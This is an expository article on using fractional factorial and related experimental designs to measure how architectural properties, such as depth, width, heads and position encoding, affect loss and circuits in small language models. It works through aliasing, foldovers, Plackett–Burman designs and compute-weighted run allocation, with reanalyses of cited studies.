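This is the defining relation. To find the alias of any effect, the team multiplies the relation by that effect and deletes letters that occur twice. Multiplying by A gives A = BCD, and multiplying by AB gives AB = CD. The full list is:

- A = BCD, B = ACD, C = ABD and D = ABC
- AB = CD, AC = BD and AD = BC

Each main effect is now aliased with a three-factor interaction, which is usually safer than being aliased with a two-factor one. But the design can't separate the interaction between depth and width from the interaction between attention type and position encoding. If the estimate for AB is large, the team has to use other knowledge to decide which of the two is responsible, or train more models.

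The choice of generator matters as much as the number of runs. If the team had set D = AB in the same eight-run table, the defining relation would have been I = ABD. The effect of position encoding would have been aliased with the interaction between depth and width, without reducing the number of runs.

Adding D does not reduce precision. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) gives the variance of each estimated effect as 4*σ*²/*N*, where *N* is the number of runs and *σ*² is the variance of a single run. With eight runs this is *σ*²/2, whether the team studies three factors or four.

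### Resolution

Box and Hunter grade these designs by resolution, which is the number of letters in the shortest term of the defining relation. The shortest term in I = ABC has three letters, so the four-run design has resolution III.

| Resolution | Main effects may be aliased with | Two-factor interactions may be aliased with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | two-factor interactions | main effects and each other | 3 factors in 4 runs |
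| IV | three-factor interactions | each other | 4 factors in 8 runs |
| V | four-factor interactions | three-factor interactions | 5 factors in 16 runs |

The last two columns give the lowest-order aliases. In a design of resolution *R*, an effect involving *p* factors is never aliased with an effect involving fewer than *R* − *p* factors.

At the economical extreme, Box and Hunter fit seven factors into eight runs, where the full factorial would need 128. They take the full factorial for A, B and C and use four generators, D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC. If interactions among three or more factors are negligible, the estimate for A is

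$$A + BD + CE + FG$$

Three interactions of 2 points each could shift the estimate for depth by 6 points. This design can be useful for a first look at many factors, but it provides only weak evidence about any one of them.

Interactions between changes to language models are sometimes large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a set of improvements to a small model together made training 7.9 times as efficient as a baseline, whereas the product of their separate gains was 21.7.

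A resolution V design avoids the most likely errors when a team wants to estimate two-factor interactions, but it needs more runs than lower-resolution designs. With five factors, it takes 16 architectures, half of the full factorial.

### Mirrored fractions

A team can train the models in one fraction of the design, look at the results, and add a second fraction to separate the aliased effects if an important estimate is ambiguous. Statisticians call the second fraction a foldover because it reverses the signs of one or more factors.

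In the four-run example, the second fraction uses C = −AB, which gives the four models that the first fraction left out. Since attention type has no effect in this invented world, the scores for each depth and width are the same as before, but the MHA and GQA labels swap. The second fraction therefore estimates C − AB and reports −3. Half the sum of the two results gives C, and half their difference gives AB:

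$$C = \frac{3 + (-3)}{2} = 0 \qquad AB = \frac{3 - (-3)}{2} = 3$$

Box and Hunter work through a larger example with four unnamed factors. They first run the eight combinations where D = ABC, then the eight where D = −ABC. The table gives some of their estimates, using letters for the factors instead of the numbers they use.

| Aliased pair | First fraction: sum | Second fraction: difference | First effect | Second effect |
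|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and BCD | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 | −0.2 |
| C and ABD | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.7 | −0.1 |
| AB and CD | −1.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| AC and BD | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | −0.4 |

The second fraction hardly changes the conclusions about A and C, because their three-factor aliases are tiny. But it shows that most of the −1.6 in the third row comes from the interaction between C and D. An experimenter with only the first fraction might have attributed the −1.6 to the interaction between A and B.

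Which signs to reverse depends on the first design. In the design with seven factors and eight runs, reversing only A separates the main effect of A and all its two-factor interactions from the other main effects and two-factor interactions. Reversing all seven factors separates every main effect from every two-factor interaction. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) recommends foldovers for this purpose because ignoring interactions can bias the estimates of main effects.

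Reversing all four factors is useless in the eight-run design because it only reproduces the same eight models. Run 1, for example, becomes run 8 and vice versa. Stat-Ease's *Foldover*, a guide from a maker of experimental-design software, advises reversing a single factor in resolution IV designs like this one.

If the second fraction is trained later, the effect of a change in conditions cannot be separated from that of an interaction between factors. In Box and Hunter's example, the average response rose from 15.0 in the first fraction to 16.2 in the second, which may be due to changed conditions or to the four-factor interaction ABCD. For neural networks, a new software version or a different type of chip could cause such a shift. A uniform shift does not bias the other estimates, because each factor is balanced within each fraction. But a team that knows it will need both fractions should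 train them together in random order.

### Five changes to a small language model

Sengupta's study of five on/off changes uses the defining relation I = GMSEH, so the design has resolution V. The letters stand for a gate on the attention output (G), the Muon optimiser (M), extra normalisation (S), a mixture of experts (E) and a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with recurrent ones (H). The study tests the 16 combinations with an odd number of changes switched on. Five have one change, ten have three, and one has all five.

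| Change | Average effect on loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| Experts | −0.098 |
| Muon | −0.051 |
| Hybrid | −0.037 |
| Extra normalisation | −0.019 |
| Gate | +0.002 |

Sengupta estimates a margin of error of about 0.004 for each effect, so all but the gate clearly lower the loss. The largest estimated two-factor interaction, 0.012, is between Muon and the hybrid. It is aliased with the three-factor interaction between the gate, extra normalisation and experts. Both seeds gave similar values, but replication cannot separate the two interactions.

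The gate provides a way to test whether higher-order interactions are negligible. Sengupta also trained the baseline with every change off, which lies outside the fraction. Adding the gate to that baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 with the first seed. If no interactions above two factors existed, this change should equal the gate's main effect minus its four two-factor interactions. With that seed's estimates, the prediction is

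$$0.0021 - (0.0108 - 0.0063 - 0.0073 + 0.0042) = +0.0007$$

The prediction and the measurement are about 0.020 apart. Sengupta estimates that a single run varies by 0.0036, which gives this gap a standard error of about 0.005, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that some of the higher-order interactions are real, though the evidence comes from one baseline run. Each interaction could be small, since the gap combines sixteen of them. The main effects of experts, Muon and the hybrid are all larger than this gap, but the two-factor estimates of around 0.01 are much less certain.

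### A staged screen of pretraining settings

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a second fractional factorial experiment on language models. It examines whether very short training runs can identify which settings matter before a team uses more compute. The study includes 613 runs, including 160 in its main replicated screen.

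The models are small transformers trained on one Nvidia A100 chip, and each run stops after a set time rather than a set amount of text. The response is validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of held-out text, so lower is better. Two of the five factors describe the architecture, including aspect ratio (B), which sets the width in proportion to the depth. The other three are training settings, including the share of training spent lowering the learning rate, which the paper calls the warmdown ratio.

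The generator E = ABCD gives a resolution V design with 16 of the 32 combinations. Chavarro Polania first ran them with one fixed seed at 2, 5 and 10 minutes, then repeated the 5- and 10-minute screens with five seeds per combination. The table gives the average change in loss when each factor goes from low to high.

| Factor | Low | High | 2 min, one seed | 5 min, five seeds | 10 min, five seeds |
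|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: depth | 6 | 8 | +0.1112 | +0.0568 | +0.0180 |
| B: aspect ratio | 48 | 72 | +0.1109 | +0.0441 | +0.0059 |
| C: learning rate | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.0597 | −0.0165 | −0.0045 |
| D: batch size, tokens | 262,144 | 524,288 | +0.1847 | +0.0818 | +0.0346 |
| E: warmdown ratio | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.0448 | +0.0054 | −0.0013 |

The large batch does the most harm, probably because doubling the batch roughly halves the number of weight updates that fit in the available time. All the clear effects shrink as runs get longer. After correction for multiple tests, A to D remain distinguishable from zero at both 5 and 10 minutes, while E does not.

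Chavarro Polania concludes that the earlier signal for E did not replicate. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because nobody reran the full 2-minute screen with several seeds. When training increased from 2 to 5 minutes, the effects of depth and batch size fell by about half and the effect of learning rate by more than two thirds. The effect of E at 2 minutes may therefore have been real but faded with longer training, or it may have been a seed artefact. Replicating the 2-minute screen would distinguish the two.

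The random seed also affected some combinations much more than others. The published intervals imply that, at 5 minutes, the standard deviation across seeds was about 0.052 for the worst combination and 0.003 for the second-best. Each run in an unreplicated screen contributes to every estimate, so a single unlucky run of a bad combination could distort them all.

#### The follow-up on interactions

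To study interactions, Chavarro Polania held batch size at its low level and varied the other four factors in blocks of 16 runs, one for each combination. There were two blocks at 5 minutes and two at 10 minutes, for a total of 64 runs. The runs used the earlier fixed-seed setup, so the reported intervals don't include variation between seeds.

| Effect | 5 min | 10 min |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (A) | +0.0227 | +0.0084 |
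| Aspect ratio (B) | +0.0210 | +0.0023 |
| Depth × aspect ratio (AB) | +0.0101 | +0.0049 |

The paper describes interactions as secondary in size to the main effects. They are smaller than the main effect of depth, but at 10 minutes the interaction between depth and aspect ratio (AB) is about twice the main effect of aspect ratio. The effect of raising the aspect ratio is therefore −0.0026 for 6-layer models (main effect minus interaction) and +0.0072 for 8-layer models (main effect plus interaction). Raising it seems to help slightly at 6 layers and do harm at 8.

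The follow-up cannot measure interactions with batch size, which may be larger still. At 5 minutes, depth adds 0.023 to the loss with the small batch, while the main screen gives 0.057 averaged over both batch sizes. If the two sets of runs are comparable, depth must add about 0.091 with the large batch. The five-seed screen could test this directly, because at resolution V the interaction between depth and batch size is aliased only with a three-factor interaction, but the paper fits only main effects to those runs.

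#### Comparison with random and greedy search

Chavarro Polania also drew five random batches of 16 from the 32 combinations and trained each for 10 minutes. The batches' best losses ranged from 1.0897 to 1.0922. The best run in the original screen reached 1.0907, and a greedy search, which kept changes that improved the result, reached 1.0903 in 20 runs. Three of the five random batches matched or beat the screen's best result, and two matched or beat the greedy search.

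These differences are too small to rank the methods. The best combination in the replicated screen has a standard deviation of about 0.0025 between seeds, which is larger than the gap between the screen's best result and that of either the greedy search or the best random batch. All five random winners had six layers and the small batch size, which agrees with the screen.

The designed screen has an advantage over random runs because it balances the factors and fixes the aliases beforehand. The paper favours the screen because it also estimates the effect of each factor, but researchers can estimate those effects from random runs too, by fitting a regression.

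#### A different ranking on other hardware

Four models then trained for 60 minutes with four seeds each: the best model from the screen, the greedy winner, an 8-layer "bridge" model with an intermediate aspect ratio of 64, and a control expected to do badly. On the A100 under Windows, the bridge had the lowest average loss at 0.975, followed by the greedy winner at 0.982, the screen's best model at 0.984 and the control at 1.002.

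On an Nvidia L40S chip under Linux, the bridge again came first, at 1.004, but the control rose to second, at 1.011, and the screen's best model fell to last, at 1.036. In runs of 12 and 24 hours with two seeds each, the bridge stayed ahead on both machines, while the control beat the greedy winner only on Linux.

The slower chip's lower throughput alone is a poor explanation for the new ranking. On the A100, the control was even further behind after 10 minutes than after 60, so stopping earlier on the same learning curves would not have put it second. The chip, the operating system and parts of the training software changed together, so the study cannot identify the cause. It does show that an effect measured under a time limit may depend on the machine as well as the architecture.

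### What the depth effect measures

The reported depth effect has a further problem that the alias table doesn't show. The training code multiplies depth by aspect ratio and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128 to get the width. It then divides the width by 128 to get the number of heads. Working this out for each architecture gives the following, with the number of weights in the layers estimated as 12*Ld*²:

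| Layers | Aspect ratio | Layers × ratio | Actual width | Heads | Weights in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48 | 288 | 384 | 3 | 10.6M |
| 8 | 48 | 384 | 384 | 3 | 14.2M |
| 6 | 72 | 432 | 512 | 4 | 18.9M |
| 8 | 72 | 576 | 640 | 5 | 39.3M |

At a ratio of 48, going from 6 to 8 layers leaves the width at 384. At a ratio of 72, the same change also raises the width from 512 to 640 and adds a head. The main effect of depth averages these two comparisons, only one of which changes depth alone. The design separates settings A and B perfectly, but they don't correspond to separate architectural properties.

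The follow-up makes it possible to divide the depth effect into its two parts, by subtracting the AB interaction for the low ratio and adding it for the high one:

| Change from 6 to 8 layers | 5 min | 10 min |
|---|---|---|
| Width stays at 384 | +0.0126 | +0.0035 |
| Width also rises from 512 to 640 | +0.0328 | +0.0133 |

With the small batch, the penalty for depth at a fixed width is less than half the follow-up's average depth effect at 10 minutes. Part of the AB interaction comes from how the factors are coded, because raising the aspect ratio widens a 6-layer model by 128 and an 8-layer model by 256.

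Rounding also affects the intermediate ratio of 64. For 8 layers it gives a width of 512, but for 6 layers it gives 384, the same network that a ratio of 48 produces. The paper compares the two depths at this ratio and describes the difference as a depth penalty at "centered width", but the width also changes. A cleaner design would set the width directly, using 384 and 512 at both depths. The study trained all four shapes, though not necessarily with the same settings.

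Even at a fixed width, the 8-layer model takes longer per step, so it sees less text within the time limit. The measured effect therefore combines adding layers with removing training data, and differs from the effect of depth at equal tokens. The bridge has 8 layers and the screen's best model has 6, and both appear to be 512 wide, based on their parameter counts. The 8-layer model was 0.007 worse than the 6-layer model at 10 minutes and 0.010 better at 60. Other settings may differ between the two, but the reversal is what one would expect if the deeper model mainly needed more time.

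The screening experiment is useful to an engineer with ten minutes on that machine because it suggests starting with a small model and a small batch. It doesn't support the claim that shallower transformers learn better.

### Use in interpretability

Fractional factorials have therefore been used at least twice to study the loss of small language models. Related designs have been used for longer to tune networks. *Six Sigma For Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, uses orthogonal arrays to tune the settings of image-recognition networks to improve performance. No interpretability study appears to have used a fractional factorial over trained architectures, although one could exist under another name.

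When interpretability researchers vary several architectural properties at once, they usually do so to get a diverse set of models. Sun and Toneva, for example, built models with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers to test their method for comparing interpretations. That range is suitable for checking that a method works on diverse networks, but estimating what each property contributes would also require planning which values to combine.

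A resolution V design could halve the number of training runs in an experiment on depth, width, number of heads, MLP width and key/value sharing, from 160 to 80 with five seeds per architecture. This would save about 4,000 chip-hours for models with 135 million parameters. The team would have to set each property directly, instead of using the aspect ratio to derive one from another, and train every model on the same text.

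Aliasing would still distort some interpretability findings at this resolution. Suppose a circuit forms only when depth (A), width (B) and the number of heads (C) are all at their high levels, and MLP width (D) and key/value sharing (E) are irrelevant. If the response is 1 when the circuit forms and 0 when it doesn't, the main effects of A, B and C are each 0.25, and so is their three-factor interaction. With I = ABCDE, ABC is aliased with DE, so the team would correctly find no main effect for MLP width or key/value sharing but would report an interaction of 0.25 between them. Training the other 16 architectures would reveal the mistake but require the full 160 runs. The team could find it with fewer runs by fixing A, B and C at their high levels and training the two missing combinations of D and E. The circuit would form in those models too, showing that MLP width and key/value sharing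 don't have to match.

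## Screening, random and constrained designs

The number of runs in a regular fraction must be a power of two. According to Woods and Lewis, a resolution V fraction typically takes too many runs for screening, where the experimenter only wants to find which of many factors matter. Several other sparse designs are smaller or more flexible. Most examples of their use come from engineering and laboratory science, so using them to explain how an architecture produces a circuit is a proposal.

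### Eleven factors in twelve runs

The 12-run Plackett–Burman design can take up to eleven factors. The team writes down one row of eleven signs, then makes each new row by moving every sign one place to the right, with the last sign returning to the front. After eleven rows it adds a twelfth row of minus signs. Chang and Li (2026), in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, print this version:

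| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + |
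| 7 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| 8 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| 9 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |

Each factor is high in six runs and low in six, and any two factors take each of their four combinations three times. The estimate of each main effect is therefore unaffected by the other main effects and has a variance of *s*²/3, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single run.

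Interactions partly mix with main effects. Multiplying columns A and B gives the column for their interaction. This column has the same sign as column C in four runs and the opposite sign in eight, so the interaction contributes (4 − 8)/12, or −1/3, of its size to the estimate for C. If the interaction is 6 points, the estimate for C will be 2 points too low. It also shifts the estimates for the other eight factors by 2 points up or down, but does not affect the estimates for A and B.

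With eleven factors, each main-effect estimate includes a third of each of 45 interactions. A regular 16-run fraction for eleven factors adds each interaction to at most one main-effect estimate, but at full size. In the smaller design, each interaction instead biases nine estimates by a third of its size. The advantage of this partial aliasing is that the data can sometimes distinguish an interaction from a main effect without further runs, because their columns are never identical.

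*Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (Xu, Phoa and Wong, 2018) reviews when this works. Any three columns of the 12-run design contain all eight combinations of their levels, so if only three properties matter, the team has a full factorial in those three, whichever they are. If four matter, the team can still estimate all their main effects and two-factor interactions, provided higher-order interactions are negligible.

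### The casting experiment

In 1992, Hamada and Wu showed that analysing only main effects can mislead. One of the experiments they reanalysed tested seven factors, A to G, on the fatigue life of repaired metal castings, using a 12-run Plackett–Burman design. The original analysis found a clear effect for F and a weaker one for D. It fitted the logarithm of lifetime as

$$\hat y = 5.73 + 0.458F - 0.258D$$

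where each letter is +1 or −1. This explained 59% of the variation, but the sign of D contradicted earlier work.

Hamada and Wu's procedure starts with the main effects. It then considers every two-factor interaction that involves at least one factor already found to matter, and keeps those that improve the fit. Next it reconsiders all the main effects, and repeats the last two steps until the model stops changing. For the castings, this gave

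$$\hat y = 5.73 + 0.458F - 0.459FG$$

which explains 89% of the variation with the same number of terms. Averaging the published results for each combination of F and G shows why:

| Average log lifetime | F low | F high |
|---|---|---|
| G low | 4.72 | 6.56 |
| G high | 5.82 | 5.82 |

F adds 1.83 when G is low and nothing when G is high. The main-effects analysis gave F's average effect, 0.92, which is wrong at both levels of G, and did not detect G.

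The interaction also explains much of the apparent effect of D, because a third of the interaction effect of −0.459, or −0.153, is included in the estimate for D. Xu and colleagues conclude that D could have looked harmful even if its true effect was slightly positive. Fitting D and the interaction together gives −0.12 for D, about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the data don't establish whether its effect is positive or negative.

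This reanalysis is convincing partly because the engineers already had reason to expect the interaction. The procedure assumes that few effects are large, and that an interaction matters only if at least one of its factors has a noticeable main effect. It could miss a circuit that forms when a model is either deep or wide but not both, since both main effects could then be zero.

### Potential outcomes

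Chang and Li analyse these designs without assuming a model of how the factors combine. Each experimental unit has twelve potential outcomes, the results it would give under each of the twelve combinations, but the experimenter sees only one of them. For architectures, a unit could be a planned training run with its seed. If $Y_i(z_j)$ is what unit *i* would score under combination *j*, and $g_{kj}$ is the sign of factor *k* in that combination, the causal effect of factor *k* on that unit is

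$$\tau_i(k) = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_{kj}\,Y_i(z_j)$$

where *N* is the number of combinations, here twelve. Assigning units to combinations at random gives an unbiased estimate of this effect averaged over all units. Estimating its uncertainty requires at least two units per combination, so a 12-run design becomes 24 runs.

However, this definition averages over only the combinations in the design, not all 2,048 combinations of the eleven factors. The effect of C under this definition therefore still includes minus one third of the interaction between A and B. The estimate is unbiased because the definition includes the aliasing. A researcher who wants the effect of C across all architectures still has to assume that interactions are small.

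One of Chang and Li's examples tests seven factors in extracting microplastics from sediment, with eight combinations and five repeats of each. The original researchers found that two factors affected the number of fragments recovered, while Chang and Li's 95% intervals exclude zero for five factors. But this design has the same kind of aliasing as Box and Hunter's design for seven factors in eight runs, so each of the five estimates still includes three two-factor interactions.

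These designs are usually used to choose which factors to study in more detail. In another of their examples, researchers making drug nanoparticles screened eight factors using twelve combinations of settings, then selected three for a full factorial design.

### Three levels and curved responses

A two-level design can't detect a best value between the two levels. If a circuit is strongest at 8 layers and equally weak at 4 and 16, comparing 4 with 16 gives an effect of zero. Definitive screening designs use three levels per factor, generally in 2*k* + 1 runs for *k* factors.

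For six factors this takes 13 runs. Twelve of them form six pairs, one for each factor. In each pair, that factor is at its middle level and the others are at their extremes, and the second run reverses every sign in the first. For example, the first factor's pair could be (0, +, −, −, −, −) and (0, −, +, +, +, +). The final run sets every factor to its middle level.

Mirroring keeps the main effects separate from both two-factor interactions and curvature. Each factor is at an extreme in ten runs, so the estimate of a main effect from low to high has a variance of 4*s*²/10. An older plan of similar size raises each factor alone from an all-low baseline, then lowers each alone from an all-high one. For six factors, it takes 14 runs and also keeps main effects separate from two-factor interactions, but its usual estimate has a variance of *s*², two and a half times as large.

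Curvature is harder to interpret. Suppose the team measures it as the average score at the extremes minus the score at the middle. With all six curvatures in the model, a 6-point interaction between width and MLP width would shift the curvature for depth by 3 points, up or down. An interaction that doesn't involve depth could therefore produce an apparent best depth.

Three-level designs suit depth, width and MLP width, which have natural middle values. On a logarithmic scale, for example, 8 layers is halfway between 4 and 16. The number of key/value heads can also take three levels, such as 2, 4 and 8. But there is no midpoint between learned and rotary position encoding, so including that choice requires a modified design.

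### More factors than runs

A supersaturated design has too few runs to estimate even the main effects separately. One construction starts from a 12-run Plackett–Burman design, keeps the six runs where the last factor is high, and deletes that factor's column. This leaves ten factors in six runs.

The estimate of each main effect now includes a third of each of the other nine, either added or subtracted. If depth and width each have an effect of 6 points, a property with no effect could appear to have one of 4 points, or the two contributions could cancel. A real effect could be hidden in the same way. If *s* is 4 points, chance alone gives each estimate a standard error of 3.3. Six scores can't determine ten effects and an average, so the analyst has to assume that most of the effects are zero.

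Woods and Lewis report that these designs have been controversial, but that simulations support them when few factors matter and their effects are large. Their examples include models of electronic circuits and planetary atmospheres. A deterministic simulation is much easier to study this way than a trained network because it has no seed variation. Six runs would give an interpretability researcher little more than suggestions for the next experiment.

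A team with many candidate properties can also change them in groups. It might raise depth, width and MLP width together in one group, and change normalisation and position encoding together in another. If changing a group has no effect, the team drops the whole group, at the risk that two opposite effects cancelled out. If there is an effect, the team needs a second experiment to find which property caused it.

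### Random subsets and sparse regression

Another approach is to draw the combinations at random and fit many possible effects at once. With levels coded as −1 and +1, the response is a sum of terms for single factors, pairs, triples and so on. The lasso, a common form of sparse regression, chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_m \beta_m x_{im}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_m |\beta_m|$$

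Here $x_{im}$ is the sign of effect *m* in run *i*. The second term penalises every nonzero coefficient, which sets small ones to exactly zero. A larger *λ* leaves fewer effects in the model.

Hazan, Klivans and Yuan applied this idea to neural networks in *Hyperparameter Optimization: A Spectral Approach* (2017). Their method trains networks at random on/off settings, uses the lasso to find the most influential settings and low-order interactions, fixes those at good values, and repeats on the rest. They reported that on a standard image-recognition task it beat random search by a factor of eight and ran at least ten times faster than two more sophisticated search methods. Their aim was to find good settings, so these figures don't show how accurately the method estimates separate effects.

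In a random design with $N$ runs, the correlation between any two effects is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size, or 0.20 with 24 runs. Even main effects are rarely exactly uncorrelated, but a planned design of the same size can make them so. Random draws are therefore a poor choice for a small experiment with simple two-level factors. They become more useful with hundreds of runs, or when factors have many levels and awkward constraints.

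### A ladder of sizes and random architectures

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used random architectures on this larger scale. They trained Llama-style language models with about 4 million to 268 million parameters, using about 32 training tokens per parameter, mainly to test whether small models can be used to predict how loss changes with size. They chose the architectures in two ways.

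The first design is a hand-made ladder with a single shape for each size. The smallest model has 2 layers, a width of 64 and one head, and the largest has 16 layers, a width of 1,024 and 16 heads. For the second design, which went up to 134 million parameters, the researchers drew the number of layers at random between 2 and 48, calculated the width that gave the target size, and then drew a number of heads that fit the width. They excluded one-layer models because induction heads can't form in them.

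Both designs also drew the learning rate, batch size and five other settings at random. Matching runs in the two designs shared these settings, so at a given size they differed only in architecture.

The ladder can't isolate the effect of one architectural property because it in effect changes depth, width and number of heads as one group. Across its seven shapes, log depth and log width have a correlation of 0.97, which inflates the variance of the estimated depth effect about 17 times. The number of heads is always the width divided by 64, so its effect is completely confounded with that of width.

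Random architectures break most of these links, but within a single size the number of layers still determines the width, apart from rounding, because of the parameter identity. Separating their effects would require combining several sizes. The number of heads also tends to rise with width, because wider models allow more heads and larger numbers are more likely to be drawn. Lourie and colleagues trained 766 random architectures but don't report separate effects of depth, width or heads.

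They found that small models are much more sensitive to their training settings. The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. They could not see a reliable relation between size and loss with only 4 or 16 configurations per size, but 256 gave an accurate one. A team that trains two small architectures with one arbitrary learning rate could therefore easily mistake a tuning difference for an architectural effect.

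Their case study is closer to attribution. They compared models that normalise the input to each block (pre-norm) with models that normalise after adding the block's output back (post-norm). For the post-norm runs, they reused the random configurations from the pre-norm runs, including depth and number of heads, and changed only the placement of normalisation. This gives about 128 matched pairs at each of three sizes, and the rest of the architecture and training settings vary from pair to pair. The average difference within pairs would estimate a main effect over a wide range of models.

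Lourie and colleagues instead compared the best losses and the distribution of losses. Pre-norm did better over the range they tested and was easier to tune, even though they gave post-norm about four times as many configurations at the two smaller sizes. That extra search should have favoured post-norm, so the result for loss is fairly strong. However, all the runs used the same random seeds, and they did not measure anything about circuits.

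### Combinations that nobody can train

Some combinations of factor levels are impossible. Suppose a team wants to test widths of 256 and 384 with 4 or 6 heads, and the number of heads must divide the width evenly. Six doesn't divide 256, so the team can't build one of the four combinations, but any standard factorial design that includes both factors requires it.

A computer can choose the runs from a list of possible architectures. The team first states which effects it wants to estimate, and gives each candidate architecture a row of signs for those effects. For any selection of runs, these rows form a matrix **X**. A D-optimal design is the selection that maximises

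$$\det(\mathbf{X}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{X})$$

A larger determinant means a smaller joint region of uncertainty for all the effects. Search programs usually start from an arbitrary selection of runs, swap one at a time for another candidate, and keep the swaps that increase the determinant.

In the example with widths and heads, six runs would allow two for each of the three possible combinations. The team can then estimate the effect of width only in models with 4 heads, and the effect of heads only at width 384. Each estimate has a variance of *s*², compared with 0.67*s*² if six runs could be spread evenly over all four combinations. The interaction cannot be estimated, whichever algorithm chooses the runs, because that would require the combination that cannot be built.

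Choosing levels that avoid the constraint is often better. For example, widths of 256 and 512 both allow 4 or 8 heads. The team can also set the head dimension separately from the width, as in Trinity Mini. A computer-chosen design is more useful when some combinations must still be excluded, for instance because the largest models don't fit in memory. Its main weakness is that it depends on the team's list of effects. If the list omits an interaction that matters, the design may confound that interaction with the main effects.

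### Paying for unequal runs

The number of runs in a design is not a good measure of the compute it needs, because larger models take more compute to train. In a standard transformer, doubling the depth roughly doubles the compute per token, and doubling the width roughly quadruples it. The four architectures that combine 4 or 8 layers with a width of 256 or 512 therefore need about 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute when trained on the same text.

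If every architecture has the same seed variation, the most precise comparison for a fixed budget gives each one a number of runs proportional to $1/\sqrt{c}$, where *c* is its cost. With a budget of 60 units, the choice looks like this:

| Layers | Width | Cost per run | Equal runs | Cost-weighted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
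| 8 | 512 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total cost** | | | 60 | 60 |
| **Variance of each main effect** | | | 0.250*s*² | 0.219*s*² |

The team averages the results across seeds for each architecture, then calculates the variance in the last column from the four averages. Otherwise, the models that take little compute would dominate the result.

The gain here is only 12.5%, which may not justify a more complicated plan, but it grows when the runs differ more in compute. Lourie and colleagues trained larger models on proportionally more text, so a run at 134 million parameters used about 1,024 times as much compute as one at 4 million. When comparing those two sizes, 32 small runs for each large one would cut the variance by almost half compared with equal numbers of each, for the same total compute.

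A cost-weighted version of D-optimality can make such choices when there are many factors. If **x** is a candidate's row of signs, adding that run multiplies the determinant by

$$1 + \mathbf{x}^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf{X}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{X})^{-1}\mathbf{x}$$

The program can divide the logarithm of this factor by the compute the run requires, then add the candidate with the highest value. This favours architectures that need little compute, unless one that needs more supplies information that the others can't. A team should still set a minimum number of large models, because a design made almost entirely of small ones gives little evidence about whether an effect persists in larger models.

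### Six properties and 24 runs

Suppose a team has found a circuit in a small language model and can afford 24 training runs to find out which of six properties affect its strength. It chooses these levels:

| Property | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A: layers | 4 | 8 |
| B: width | 256 | 512 |
| C: query heads | 4 | 8 |
| D: MLP width, as a multiple of width | 2 | 4 |
| E: query heads per key/value head | 1 | 4 |
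| F: position encoding | learned | rotary |

All 64 combinations are possible, so the team doesn't need a computer-chosen design to work around missing combinations. It trains every model on the same text and lets the parameter count vary. Both the full factorial and the 32-run half fraction are too large. The main candidates are below, with *s* again at 4 points.

| Design | Architectures | Standard error of a main effect | Main effects mix with two-factor interactions? |
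|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Burman, two seeds each | 12 | 1.6 | yes, a third of each |
| Plackett–Burman plus its mirror image | 24 | 1.6 | no |
| Regular quarter fraction, eight runs repeated | 16 | 1.7 | no |
| Definitive screening, eleven runs unspent | 13 | 2.5 | no |

The mirrored Plackett–Burman design is the best choice here. The team trains the twelve architectures defined by columns A to F of the 12-run table, and twelve more with every sign reversed. All 24 are different. Compared with training the first twelve twice, this removes two-factor interactions from the main-effect estimates without reducing precision.

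The quarter fraction has a similar standard error, and its repeated runs measure seed variation directly. But some of its two-factor interactions are fully aliased with each other. In the mirrored design, any four properties appear in all 16 combinations. If one of the six properties turns out not to matter, the team can estimate all ten two-factor interactions among the other five, assuming higher-order interactions are negligible. The team can't estimate all 15 two-factor interactions among the six, because the 24 runs contain only eleven independent comparisons for them.

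Besides the main effects, the design has six other comparisons that reflect only chance and interactions of three or five factors, so the team can use them to estimate the noise roughly. One of these is the difference between the two halves of the design, so the team should train both halves together in random order, as with any foldover.

The design can still produce false effects when a circuit needs three properties at once. In the earlier example, where a circuit forms only when depth, width and the number of heads are all high, the three main effects and the three-factor interaction were each 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Here a third of that interaction, about 0.08, would be added to or subtracted from the estimated effect of each of the other three properties. The team would probably rank the properties correctly, but would need to check the smaller effects before treating them as real.

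A team that expected the circuit to peak at a middle depth would do better with a definitive screening design. The team would have to either hold the position encoding fixed or modify the design, and it could use the remaining runs for repeats.

Ignoring the vocabulary table and the comparisons between tokens, the largest of the 64 possible models takes about 15 times as much compute to train as the smallest. The plan's 24 runs together use about as much compute as nine runs of the largest model, and the twelve wide models account for 80% of that. If the limit is chip time rather than the number of runs, the team could train the twelve narrow models with a second seed for a fifth more compute. This would lower the variance of every main effect by a quarter and provide twelve pairs of runs for measuring seed variation directly.

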